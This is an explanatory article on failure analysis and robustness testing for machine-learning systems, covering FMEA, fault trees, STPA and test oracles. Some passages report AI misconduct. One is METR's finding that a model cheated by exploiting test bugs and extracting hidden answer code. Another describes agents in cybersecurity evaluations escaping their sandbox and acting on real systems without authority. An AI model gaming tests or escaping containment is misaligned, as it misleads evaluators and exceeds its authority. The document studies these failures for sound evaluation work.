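# Failure analysis and robustness testing for machine-learning systems

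## What counts as a failure, and what causes it

Failure analysis is the branch of engineering that studies how products fail, what made them fail and whether a repair has removed the cause. In the companion practice of robustness testing, testers deliberately alter a product's inputs or operating conditions and check whether it still behaves acceptably. Manufacturers, reliability engineers and software testers developed both practices for things that people design part by part. A machine-learning system contains at least one part whose behaviour comes from examples instead. The older methods still apply to such systems, from image classifiers to assistants built on language models, but some of their basic terms, including "failure", change meaning.

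### The model and the system

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. The error rate is the share of test cases on which the output is wrong. Language models are trained the same way, on text. They learn to predict how a passage continues, and further training adapts that skill to answering questions and following instructions. The text that contains the question or instructions is called the prompt. An agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls software tools and acts over many steps.

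People use machine-learning models as part of larger systems. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine-learning component as the trained model together with the data pipeline that prepares its inputs and, where needed, a step that reformats its outputs. The system is the larger software that relies on one or more such components. An assistant in daily use also depends on its prompts, the documents it can search, the tools it can call, the serving software that runs the model and returns its answers, and the people who act on those answers.

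Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example of why the larger boundary matters. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single part seems to have failed. The model could well have passed a test on its own, since it repeated what the search returned.

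### Faults and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system, has a settled vocabulary for such chains of events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, which may or may not lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Machine-learning researchers, however, use "error" for a wrong prediction. From here on, "error" has the machine-learning meaning, and "incorrect internal state" replaces the dependability term.

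A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. The incorrect state then spreads through the computation. A later step may overwrite it, or a redundant part may compensate for it. The system fails only if the incorrect state reaches the interface where the user receives the service. A component's failure is in turn a fault in the system that contains it, so the same chain repeats at every scale.

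The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of bears. If its training photographs mostly showed bears in snow, the fault is in the data. The fault stays dormant as long as bears appear in snow and dogs appear on grass. A photograph of a dog in snow can activate it, and the classifier fails when it labels the dog a bear. Whether the surrounding system also fails depends on its design. A ranger who checks every photograph can correct the label, but a gate that locks automatically when the classifier reports a bear will lock because of a dog.

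Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification can itself be faulty. They accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". Following their scheme, we can define a failure as behaviour of a system, as delivered, that departs from what its users or owners required of it under stated conditions. A fault is a defect in data, code, weights, prompt, tools or procedure that can cause a failure.

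### What changes when a component is learned

A programmer can check a tax calculator against the tax code, but no equivalent document defines when an image contains a car. According to the National Academies, the data serve as the specification instead, and they are always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should produce a response between their labels. Existing methods of mathematical proof certify resistance only to narrow classes of altered input and do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing.

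A programmer can often step through a conventional program to find the faulty instruction, but a network's weights act jointly, and no single weight is the mistake. The defects that an engineer can identify tend to arise earlier, in the training data or the learning method. The National Academies list gaps in the training data, a tendency of learning methods to favour common cases over rare ones, spurious cues such as the snow, and wrong labels from human annotators.

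The National Academies write that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", so designers have to plan for some wrong outputs. Suppose a hospital accepts a classifier on the condition that it misses at most 2% of fractures. One missed fracture is a wrong output, and if nobody else catches it, the patient has received a failed service. Whether the classifier has broken its requirement depends on the share of fractures it misses overall. Avižienis and colleagues call it a dependability failure when service failures are more frequent or more severe than acceptable. For a learned component, judging the whole record of cases often matters more than judging any one of them.

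Outputs can also vary between runs. Developers usually let a language model choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Conventional software can have a similar problem. Avižienis and colleagues call faults "elusive" when nobody can activate them at will, and they put most of the design faults that remain in large, complex software in this class, because activation needs a rare combination of internal state and request. However, an engineer who recreates that combination recreates the failure. With sampled text, the randomness is deliberate, and the only way to measure how much results vary is to repeat the request. Pan and colleagues therefore include among their measures how often all *k* repeated trials succeed. This rate can be much lower than the average success rate. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs,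 with each run independent of the others, succeeds in eight consecutive runs only 43% of the time.

People can still list in advance the qualities that a system ought to have. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), the European edition of the 2023 standard ISO/IEC 25059, does this by extending the general quality model for software. Its product model includes user controllability, functional adaptability, functional correctness, robustness, transparency and intervenability (roughly, whether an operator can step in). The standard changes the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects). ISO lists a draft second edition that will replace the 2023 text.

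Lewis and colleagues object that the standard mixes qualities of the system with qualities of the component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. A team that trains a model cannot assess co-existence on its own, but someone can derive a limit on response time or memory from it and give the team that limit. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two studies and merged them into 80 groups. They judged 44 groups testable on the component and 10 testable only on the whole system. Further merging left 30 attributes in seven categories.

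The distinction is sound, and it correctly classifies the maintenance assistant's problem. The evidence that testers need the new list is weaker. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 invited practitioners which properties they test, and accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, with the next most frequent properties at about 6% each. But the question covered what people "should" test as well as what they do test, so the answers don't measure current practice alone. The respondents also rated the attributes for importance, but those ratings don't show that a team with the list catches more failures than a team without it.

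### A reliability claim in three parts

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim has meaning only with a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence, so "our assistant is 95% accurate" is not enough on its own. The failure definition has to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, for instance a privacy breach on the way to a correct answer. The envelope states the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim should hold, including hostile ones. The evidence comes from testing before release and monitoring afterwards. A change to the prompt, the model or a tool makes some of that evidence out of date, and the affected parts need to be retested.

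A claim in this form might read: "When licensed technicians ask about the current pump catalogue with document search switched on, this version of the assistant cites a superseded procedure in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, based on 10,000 answers that engineers checked in the spring." This claim is less striking than the one about 95%, but a buyer can check whether it is true.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* is a perspective paper, so the three-part claim rests on argument and on long experience with other machines. Its worked examples cover self-driving cars on public roads, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors. None involves a language-model agent, and the programme is still a proposal for agents.

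### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues also sort failures by where in the system they arise.

| Level | What fails | Typical mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | The model, data pipeline, document retrieval or serving software | Wrong prediction, unsupported statement, slow response, changed data format |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of sensing, planning and acting | Wrong tool, stale memory, skipped check, endless retries |
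| 3. Agent conduct | The agent's compliance with its authority and with rules on honesty, privacy and safety | Unauthorised action, action outside the agreed scope |
| 4. Network and governance | The arrangement of several agents and the oversight of them | Facts lost in handoffs, cascades, agents that fail together |

They place two well-known incidents mainly at the component level: a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Failures of the operational loop and failures of agent conduct take more care to distinguish. A loop failure means the agent did not carry out its checks and stopping rules, while a conduct failure means it exceeded its authority. For example, an agent can obey every stopping rule and still send a confidential file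 to the wrong firm because no rule covers that case.

The network level matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, 1% of bad outputs get past both. If both run on the same model and tend to miss the same outputs, the figure can approach 10%. For this reason, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components.

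Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the levels overlap. They apply all four to recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents under test reached real systems: the agent found a route out to the network (component), continued past the sandbox that should have contained it (loop), affected real systems without authority (conduct) and so exposed weak oversight (governance). A tally by level will therefore not add up to the number of incidents. The component label is also debatable, since the open route was a defect in the test set-up and finding it took skill on the agent's part. The framework seems most useful for keeping investigators from looking only at the model.

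### Disputed verdicts

Suppose a nurse asks a model for a drug dose. In its written reasoning, the model confuses two units, then makes a multiplication error that happens to cancel the first mistake, so it gives the right dose. Pan and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure. Avižienis and colleagues, however, don't count an incorrect internal state as a failure if it never reaches the interface.

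One argument for the stricter verdict is that the slips will not cancel for the next patient. Another is that a reasoning step that triggers an action may cause harm before there is any final answer. But Pan and colleagues concede that a fluent chain of reasoning can be composed after the fact, so whoever grades the text may be grading the write-up and not the computation. The definition of failure settles most of this once somebody states the requirement. If the nurse sees and relies on the reasoning, or if it triggers an action, the invalid step is part of what the system delivers and counts as a failure. If she sees only the number, the step is evidence of a fault that needs repair.

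Refusals cause a similar dispute. When a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the question to a person, Pan and colleagues count that as a success. By that rule, a system that declined every question would never fail. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions, answers 67 correctly and 3 wrongly, and declines 30. It was wrong on 3% of all the questions and 4.3% of those it answered, and it left 33% without a correct answer. To choose among these figures, the system's owner has to specify which questions it should be able to answer, so that refusing one of them can count as unjustified.

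A measurement from June 2026 illustrates how much such a choice can change a published number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

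METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and the collected data were the same each time. METR does not consider any of the three "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities.

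Each rule rests on an assumption. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, which nobody observed, while scoring it as a success treats exploiting the test as doing the task. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The standard rule, which scores cheats as failures, is the best choice for claims about what a system delivers, since a customer who ordered a working program has not received one if the code merely satisfies the tests. However, it may understate the most the model could do. The exploitable bugs are faults in the test, and METR adds that the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. METR also says that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but that the review changed none of its conclusions.

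The difficulty affects more than one model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety. METR has since changed its own suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the suite to measure greater capabilities, but evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating.

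Once a team has decided what counts as a failure, it lists and ranks the ways the system could fail, often on a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet. It then tests the system under ordinary and altered conditions, using a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output passes. The team groups the failures it finds, diagnoses the faults behind them, and measures how often the system fails in use. It then corrects the system and tests it again, repeating both steps until new tests confirm that the fix worked.

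## Failure modes: listing and ranking them before testing

An FMEA worksheet has a row for each way the system could fail. Aerospace and car manufacturers have long used the method, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber recount in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). The team lists these failures from its own knowledge and imagination, since the system may not have failed yet.

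### Filling in the worksheet

The team starts with a function, something the system or one of its parts has to do. For each function, it lists the failure modes in a table, along with the effect of each on the user, the likely cause, and any existing control that would prevent or catch the failure. It then gives each row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the team expects the failure. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice before it does harm, so a 10 means it will probably go unnoticed until then. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the rows with the highest numbers first, changes the design or adds a control, and scores the rows again.

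*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) includes a completed worksheet for a hospital that uses a model to find tumours on scans. The model marks suspicious areas, which a physician then interprets. Three of the worksheet's rows cover faulty model output.

| Cause of the faulty output | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
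|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | Treatment starts late | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that is not robust | Tumour goes unmarked and the patient may get the wrong treatment | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Scan of a kind the model was not built for | Output is wrong, but usually looks wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Mercolli and colleagues call the scores illustrative. They leave the hospital's existing controls out of the first pass to avoid biasing the scoring. The priority number of 240 also reflects their worst-case assumption about a model whose robustness nobody has measured. On a second pass, the team would count the physician's review as a control and lower the detection score. If they lowered it to 4, the priority number would drop to 96.

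The occurrence scale works well for procedures that rarely go wrong, but it doesn't distinguish between the higher error rates of many useful models. In the version that Mercolli and colleagues take from radiotherapy, a failure scores 10 once it happens in more than 5% of cases, so a model that is wrong on 6% of scans gets the same score as one that is wrong on 40%.

### The training pipeline and the deployed system

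An engineer can list what each part of a bicycle is for, but nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. Adaptations of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning therefore have to base the rows of their tables on something else. Two published versions base them on the process that produces the model and on the system that uses it.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues take the first approach. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They adapt process FMEA, a manufacturing variant in which each row belongs to a production step. They treat model development as a production process with eleven steps, from the request for data through collection, training and deployment to the analysis of feedback from the field. Their template comes with failure modes, causes and controls for each step, and guide words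 such as "missing" and "too little" to help the team think of others.

A slow data request, for example, can leave a model trained on data from a past season. A test set derived from the training data can make the model look more reliable than it is. A model that keeps learning after release can acquire untested behaviour, so the method suggests switching that learning off. Some of the other controls are less convincing matches for the failures they address. The method recommends automated tuning of settings as the control for choosing the wrong algorithm, but tuning would leave that algorithm in place.

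Schmitt and colleagues designed the method to fill a gap in the safety standards for autonomous vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by an inadequate function, even if nothing has broken, and one of its annexes describes an analysis of how developers train a model before release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for acceptable training data and acceptable robustness to variation in the data. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for analyses showing that developers applied sound engineering practice to the pipeline. According to Schmitt and colleagues, none of the three prescribes a technique for the whole pipeline. ISO TR 5469 mentions FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on it.

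Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA table lists twelve failure modes of the deployed system. For each, it gives the level (one of four, from component to governance), the typical causes, the signals that would reveal the failure and the controls that would limit it. In one row, an agent reuses stale information because its memory store never discards anything. The signal is a recurring unsupported claim, and the controls include letting old entries expire. In another, an agent takes an unsafe action because it has more permissions than the task needs. The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so a team can use it to start a worksheet but not to rank the failure modes.

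The AI-FMEA and the ML FMEA each miss faults that the other can find. If a team has tested its model on near-copies of the training images, a reviewer using the AI-FMEA table might notice that the model performs poorly in service, but a reviewer following the ML FMEA would check the test set before release. If an agent runs on a well-trained model and has permission to delete customers' files, the model could pass all eleven steps of the pipeline without anyone questioning that permission. Both versions cover drift, the change in conditions after release.

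A company's access to the model also affects which method it can use. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot inspect how the developer collected the data or trained the model, so it can fill in little of the ML FMEA beyond the last few steps, though it can fill in most of the AI-FMEA. A company that trains and operates its own model has reason to use both. Both methods are still untested. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, and Pan and colleagues present their table without a trial.

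### What the priority number means

Suppose one failure mode has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 2, and another scores 4 on all three scales. The first might kill someone and has a priority number of 40. The second is a moderate nuisance and has a priority number of 64, so the team would deal with it first.

The scores are ordinal, which means they give an order but don't measure how far apart things are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could label its top severity category 20 instead of 10 without changing the order of the categories. The first mode would then have a priority number of 80 and would outrank the second. The team cannot use this ranking to determine which risk is greater, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

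Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles, list further oddities. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as a product of three scores. Several of those, such as 60 and 72, arise from 24 different combinations, which may carry very different risks. The effect of a small change also depends on the other scores. A mode with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 has a priority number of 192, and so does a mode with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. If severity rises by one point, the first number increases to 256 and the second only to 216.

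Multiplying the scores would make sense if they were actual quantities, because the expected harm from a failure mode is the probability that it happens, times the probability that nobody notices, times the harm it then does. But the scores compress these quantities unevenly. On the scales that Mercolli and colleagues use, the occurrence score rises from 1 to 10 while the frequency it represents rises at least 500-fold, from under 0.01% to over 5%. The detection score covers at least a 2,000-fold range.

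Many engineers have replaced the priority number with an action-priority table, which assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and gives severity the most weight. A team might rule, for example, that a mode with severity 9 or 10 never gets a low priority. The potentially fatal mode would then get at least a medium priority, and the moderate one could get a low priority. The scores are still estimates, and somebody has to justify the cut-offs. If the rule is too strict, an almost impossible catastrophe will take up time the team needs for a failure that happens every day.

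Ranking failure modes by severity first suits learned components better than ranking them by risk priority number. A hospital can judge how bad a missed tumour would be without knowing anything about the model, but occurrence and detection are much harder to estimate before running the model on realistic cases. It is reasonable to choose what to test first by severity, and to replace the occurrence and detection scores with measurements as they come in.

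### Fault trees and failures that come together

In FMEA, the team starts from the parts or steps and works out the consequences of each failure. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from one bad outcome and work backwards to the events that could produce it. They join the events with OR gates, where any one of the events below is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must happen.

In Mercolli and colleagues' fault tree for their hospital, the bad outcome is a wrong treatment. It happens if the physician prescribes the wrong treatment OR the staff administer a treatment wrongly. One cause of a wrong prescription is that the model's output is wrong AND the physician doesn't notice. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is wrong on 5% of scans, the physician overlooks 10% of its mistakes, and staff administer 0.1% of treatments wrongly.

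- **AND gate:** 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so 0.5% of patients get a wrong prescription.
- **OR gate:** 1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.006, so about 0.6% get a wrong treatment.

Mercolli and colleagues treat the AND gate as a safety feature. They argue that a hospital could in principle concentrate its controls on the physician's review and tolerate an unreliable model, although they recommend several barriers in practice. The argument depends on the 10% figure, which has to be the share of the model's mistakes that the physician overlooks. Those mistakes may occur on the hardest scans, and the physician may look less carefully after the model has reported nothing. If the physician overlooks 40% of the model's mistakes, 2% of patients get a wrong prescription and the total rises to about 2.1%, more than three times the first estimate.

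A second model adds less protection than it seems to if, like two checkers that run on the same model, it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Let both models be wrong on a share *p* of scans, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, with 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for mistakes on exactly the same scans. The chance that both are wrong is then

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

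With *p* = 5%, both models are wrong on 0.25% of scans if their errors are uncorrelated, and on about 2.6%, ten times as many, if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second model roughly halves the number of mistakes that reach the physician, instead of cutting it by a factor of 20 as it would if the errors were uncorrelated.

Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they recommend measuring how often components fail jointly or calculating bounds that allow for dependence. Dependence matters most at AND gates, which represent safeguards. In the worst case, the combined probability at an AND gate equals that of the least likely event below it. In the example, a hospital that knows nothing about the correlation can only be sure that both models are wrong on no more than 5% of scans. Dependence matters much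 less at an OR gate. In the first calculation, the probability of a wrong prescription, wrong administration or both lies between 0.5% and 0.6%, however dependent the two errors are.

### Unsafe control without a broken part

The maintenance assistant that passed on a superseded procedure is hard to analyze with either method, because each part did roughly what its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is meant for such cases. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

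Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes hazard analysis in four stages. Analysts first name the losses that the owners and users want to avoid, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses under bad conditions. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent. Third, they look for ways each command, or control action, could be unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could come about.

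The third stage uses four prompts. For the maintenance assistant, one control action is a records office withdrawing an old procedure from the search index.

| Prompt | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The office leaves the old procedure in the index |
| The action happens and creates a hazard | The office withdraws the current procedure by mistake |
| The timing or order is wrong | The office withdraws the old procedure after a technician has used it |
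| The duration is wrong | The office suspends searches during the update and lifts the suspension too soon |

A team could easily miss the first case in an FMEA of the assistant's parts. The STPA diagram might show that the office gets no feedback when an old procedure is still in the index. The team can turn that finding into a safety constraint, such as requiring the assistant to check a document's status before citing it.

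Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for letting a language-model agent do supervised research inside an AI company. Mylius found possible causes of harm in the software, such as a function that might not do all that its designers assumed, and in the organisation, such as security staff who lacked the authority to enforce a procedure. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss. At the time, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards.

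The trial is weak evidence that STPA works better than the alternatives. The original plan was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so any second analysis would probably have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also did not compare the scenarios with failures in a real deployment.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help people carry out safety analyses. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its answers and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed while validation errors remain, and two documents that come from different versions of the model without any warning. A better language model would not remove most of these hazards, since they arise from the software and procedures around it.

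STPA may take less work than its diagrams suggest. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a hindsight judgement about conventional software, but it concerns real incidents.

### Practitioners' first impressions

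Whether either method gets used depends partly on the people who would have to use it. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. In each interview, held between June and August 2022, the interviewer first asked about current practice, then explained each method for about five minutes and discussed it with the participant for about ten. The example was a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

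Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give structure to work they otherwise did by brainstorming and improvised tests. They liked the ordered steps of FMEA, some of which resembled exercises they already ran. But they noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with the system, and one researcher doubted that anyone could separate the functions of a large model. They liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose, but they thought it would be harder to introduce because it needs more coordination between teams and a less linear way of thinking about causes.

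The participants' main doubts were about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several participants also wondered how anyone could analyse a system with no fixed use, such as a large language model. That objection has become more important since 2022 because companies now build many different products on the same few models. It matters less to a team analysing one product with a stated operational envelope than to the developer of the underlying model.

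These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. Rismani and colleagues also recruited many participants through their own contacts and referrals. The interviews are good evidence about obstacles to adoption, which the participants knew firsthand, but they cannot show whether either method finds more failures. Some participants wanted concrete evidence of that before they would try STPA.

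### Comparing the worksheet with later failures

The most direct test is to compare a completed worksheet with reported incidents. Shebl and colleagues did this at two English teaching hospitals, where two teams of staff carried out an FMEA of how two antibiotics were prescribed, given and monitored. The researchers then took 22 relevant incidents from the hospitals' reporting database for the preceding three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them. Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

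The scores matched the incident database less well than the lists did. The teams expected most of their failure modes to occur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' severity scores were also higher than those in the database. The database isn't a perfect standard, because staff may not report every incident and may judge severity by the harm that followed. Still, two groups of experienced people failed to list an omitted dose, which is a fairly obvious possibility.

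*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, where the FMEA failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. In both studies, neither of which involved machine learning, the worksheet covered roughly 60 to 65% of reported incidents. It is a useful starting list, but a team that tests only what is on it will miss many failures.

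No study discussed here checks an FMEA or STPA of a machine-learning system against the failures that users later encountered. Some evaluations compare risk scores before and after a change. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes one in which the average and maximum scores of an automated planning tool fell after the developers added automated checks. The lower scores reflect the team's belief that the checks will work, which someone still has to test. Language models may make the lists of failure modes longer, but longer lists also need checking against real failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had specialists use four language models to propose failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system.

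The closest thing to a test on a learned system comes from the same planning system, which uses artificial intelligence to outline tumours and organs and plan the radiation. Its FMEA had produced 290 failure modes, and the largest group concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload the outlines, according to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted mistakes matching several of the failure modes in patient files and asked clinical staff to review the files without telling them that mistakes might be present.

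One planted mistake was a wrong choice of lymph nodes in a treatment request. This type of mistake had a detection score of 2 on the worksheet, meaning a reviewer should almost certainly catch it, but two of the first four doctors missed it. Nealon and colleagues then redesigned the form, and five new doctors caught every planted mistake. In another test, medical physicists reviewed outlines from which the researchers had deleted several slices. The detection score for this mistake was 5, in the middle of the scale, but all the physicists missed the gap, even though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The researchers decided that the hospital should not rely on that review to catch faulty outlines, and gave the job to the radiation oncologists who approve the final plan.

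The groups were tiny, and reviewers might behave differently with real patients. But the tests needed only a handful of people and mock cases, and they replaced two guesses with observations. A team can run similar tests for any row whose priority number is low mainly because someone is supposed to notice the failure.

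## Test oracles: how a tester knows that an output is wrong

Nealon and colleagues knew exactly what the reviewers should find in the patient files because they had planted the mistakes themselves. Testers of machine-learning systems rarely have that advantage. They can collect a million new sentences or photographs, but nobody has written down the right output for most of them. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, because the tester has no ready test oracle, or way to decide whether an output is right.

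*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists four properties of language models that make it harder to tell whether an output is wrong. Their outputs are open-ended, one question can have several good answers, a small change of context can change the answer, and the same question can get different answers on different runs. Even two human graders may disagree about what is correct. Many companies also build products on a model that someone else trained, so they never needed labelled examples for training and have none left over for testing.

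### Five kinds of oracle

| Oracle | How it works | Wrongly fails an output when | Wrongly passes an output when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A person writes down the right output in advance or grades the output afterwards | The label is wrong, or there is a second good answer | The grader overlooks a mistake |
| Executable check | A program runs the output or measures some property of it | The check demands something the task did not mention | The check covers too little |
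| Second model | The tester compares the outputs of two or more models | The other model is wrong | Both models make the same mistake |
| Model judge | A language model grades the output against written instructions | The judge misreads the task | A fluent mistake convinces the judge |
| Relation between outputs | The tester changes the input in a known way and compares the outputs | The change also altered the right answer | The outputs are wrong in a consistent way |

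A tester has to pay for labels for every new case, but can write a check or a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs. Executable checks suit computer code, which a tester can run, but no program can determine whether a summary is fair. A tester can also easily compare a model's output with a second model's. The testing tool DeepXplore, for example, looked for inputs on which several networks disagreed. Agreement is weak evidence that an output is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as with two checkers built on the same model.

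No oracle is always right, and wrong verdicts do the most damage when real failures are rare. Let *r* be the true share of bad outputs, *a* the share of good outputs that the oracle wrongly fails, and *m* the share of bad outputs that it misses. The tester then sees a failure rate of

*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*a*.

Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, and the oracle wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs and misses 20% of the bad ones. The tester measures a failure rate of 8.75%, and more than half of the reported failures are false alarms.

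### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still test a sine program, because the sine of 1.2 equals the sine of π − 1.2. The tester runs the program on both numbers and reports a failure if the results differ. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this approach in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. The sine example comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 45 papers that apply the method to models of computer code.

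Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. Let *f* be the system under test and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication from an input relation *R*ᵢ to an output relation *R*ₒ:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

The oracle reports a failure when the input relation holds and the output relation does not. The tester usually edits an existing input, called the source input, to produce a follow-up input that satisfies *R*ᵢ.

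The same researchers built a tool to automate this for language models. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) demonstrates it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the relation that extra spaces in the input should not change the answer.

1. **Source input.** A one-sentence passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question is which geological features glaciers formed. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer.
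2. **Source output.** The model answers "unknown".
3. **Follow-up input.** The tool inserts spaces at random, so *R*ᵢ holds.
4. **Follow-up output.** The model answers "cirque".
5. **Verdict.** *R*ₒ requires the same answer twice. The answers differ, so the tool reports a failure.

The tool needed no label to detect this error, but it can't determine which answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues count "unknown" as correct because the passage does not state that glaciers formed anything. Glaciers do carve cirques, so a human labeller who knew some geology and forgot the instruction might have marked the wrong answer as right.

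A tester learns much less from a satisfied relation than from a violated one, because a faulty program can also satisfy the relation. For example, a sine program that returns zero for every number always passes the test above.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a procedure for testing language software. The tester draws a grid with a row for each ability the task needs, such as handling negation or people's names, and a column for each of three types of test.

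- A **minimum functionality test** is a batch of short, simple cases with known answers. Testers can generate hundreds from one template by filling the slots in a sentence like "I didn't love the food" with other words.
- An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone.
- A **directional expectation test** changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

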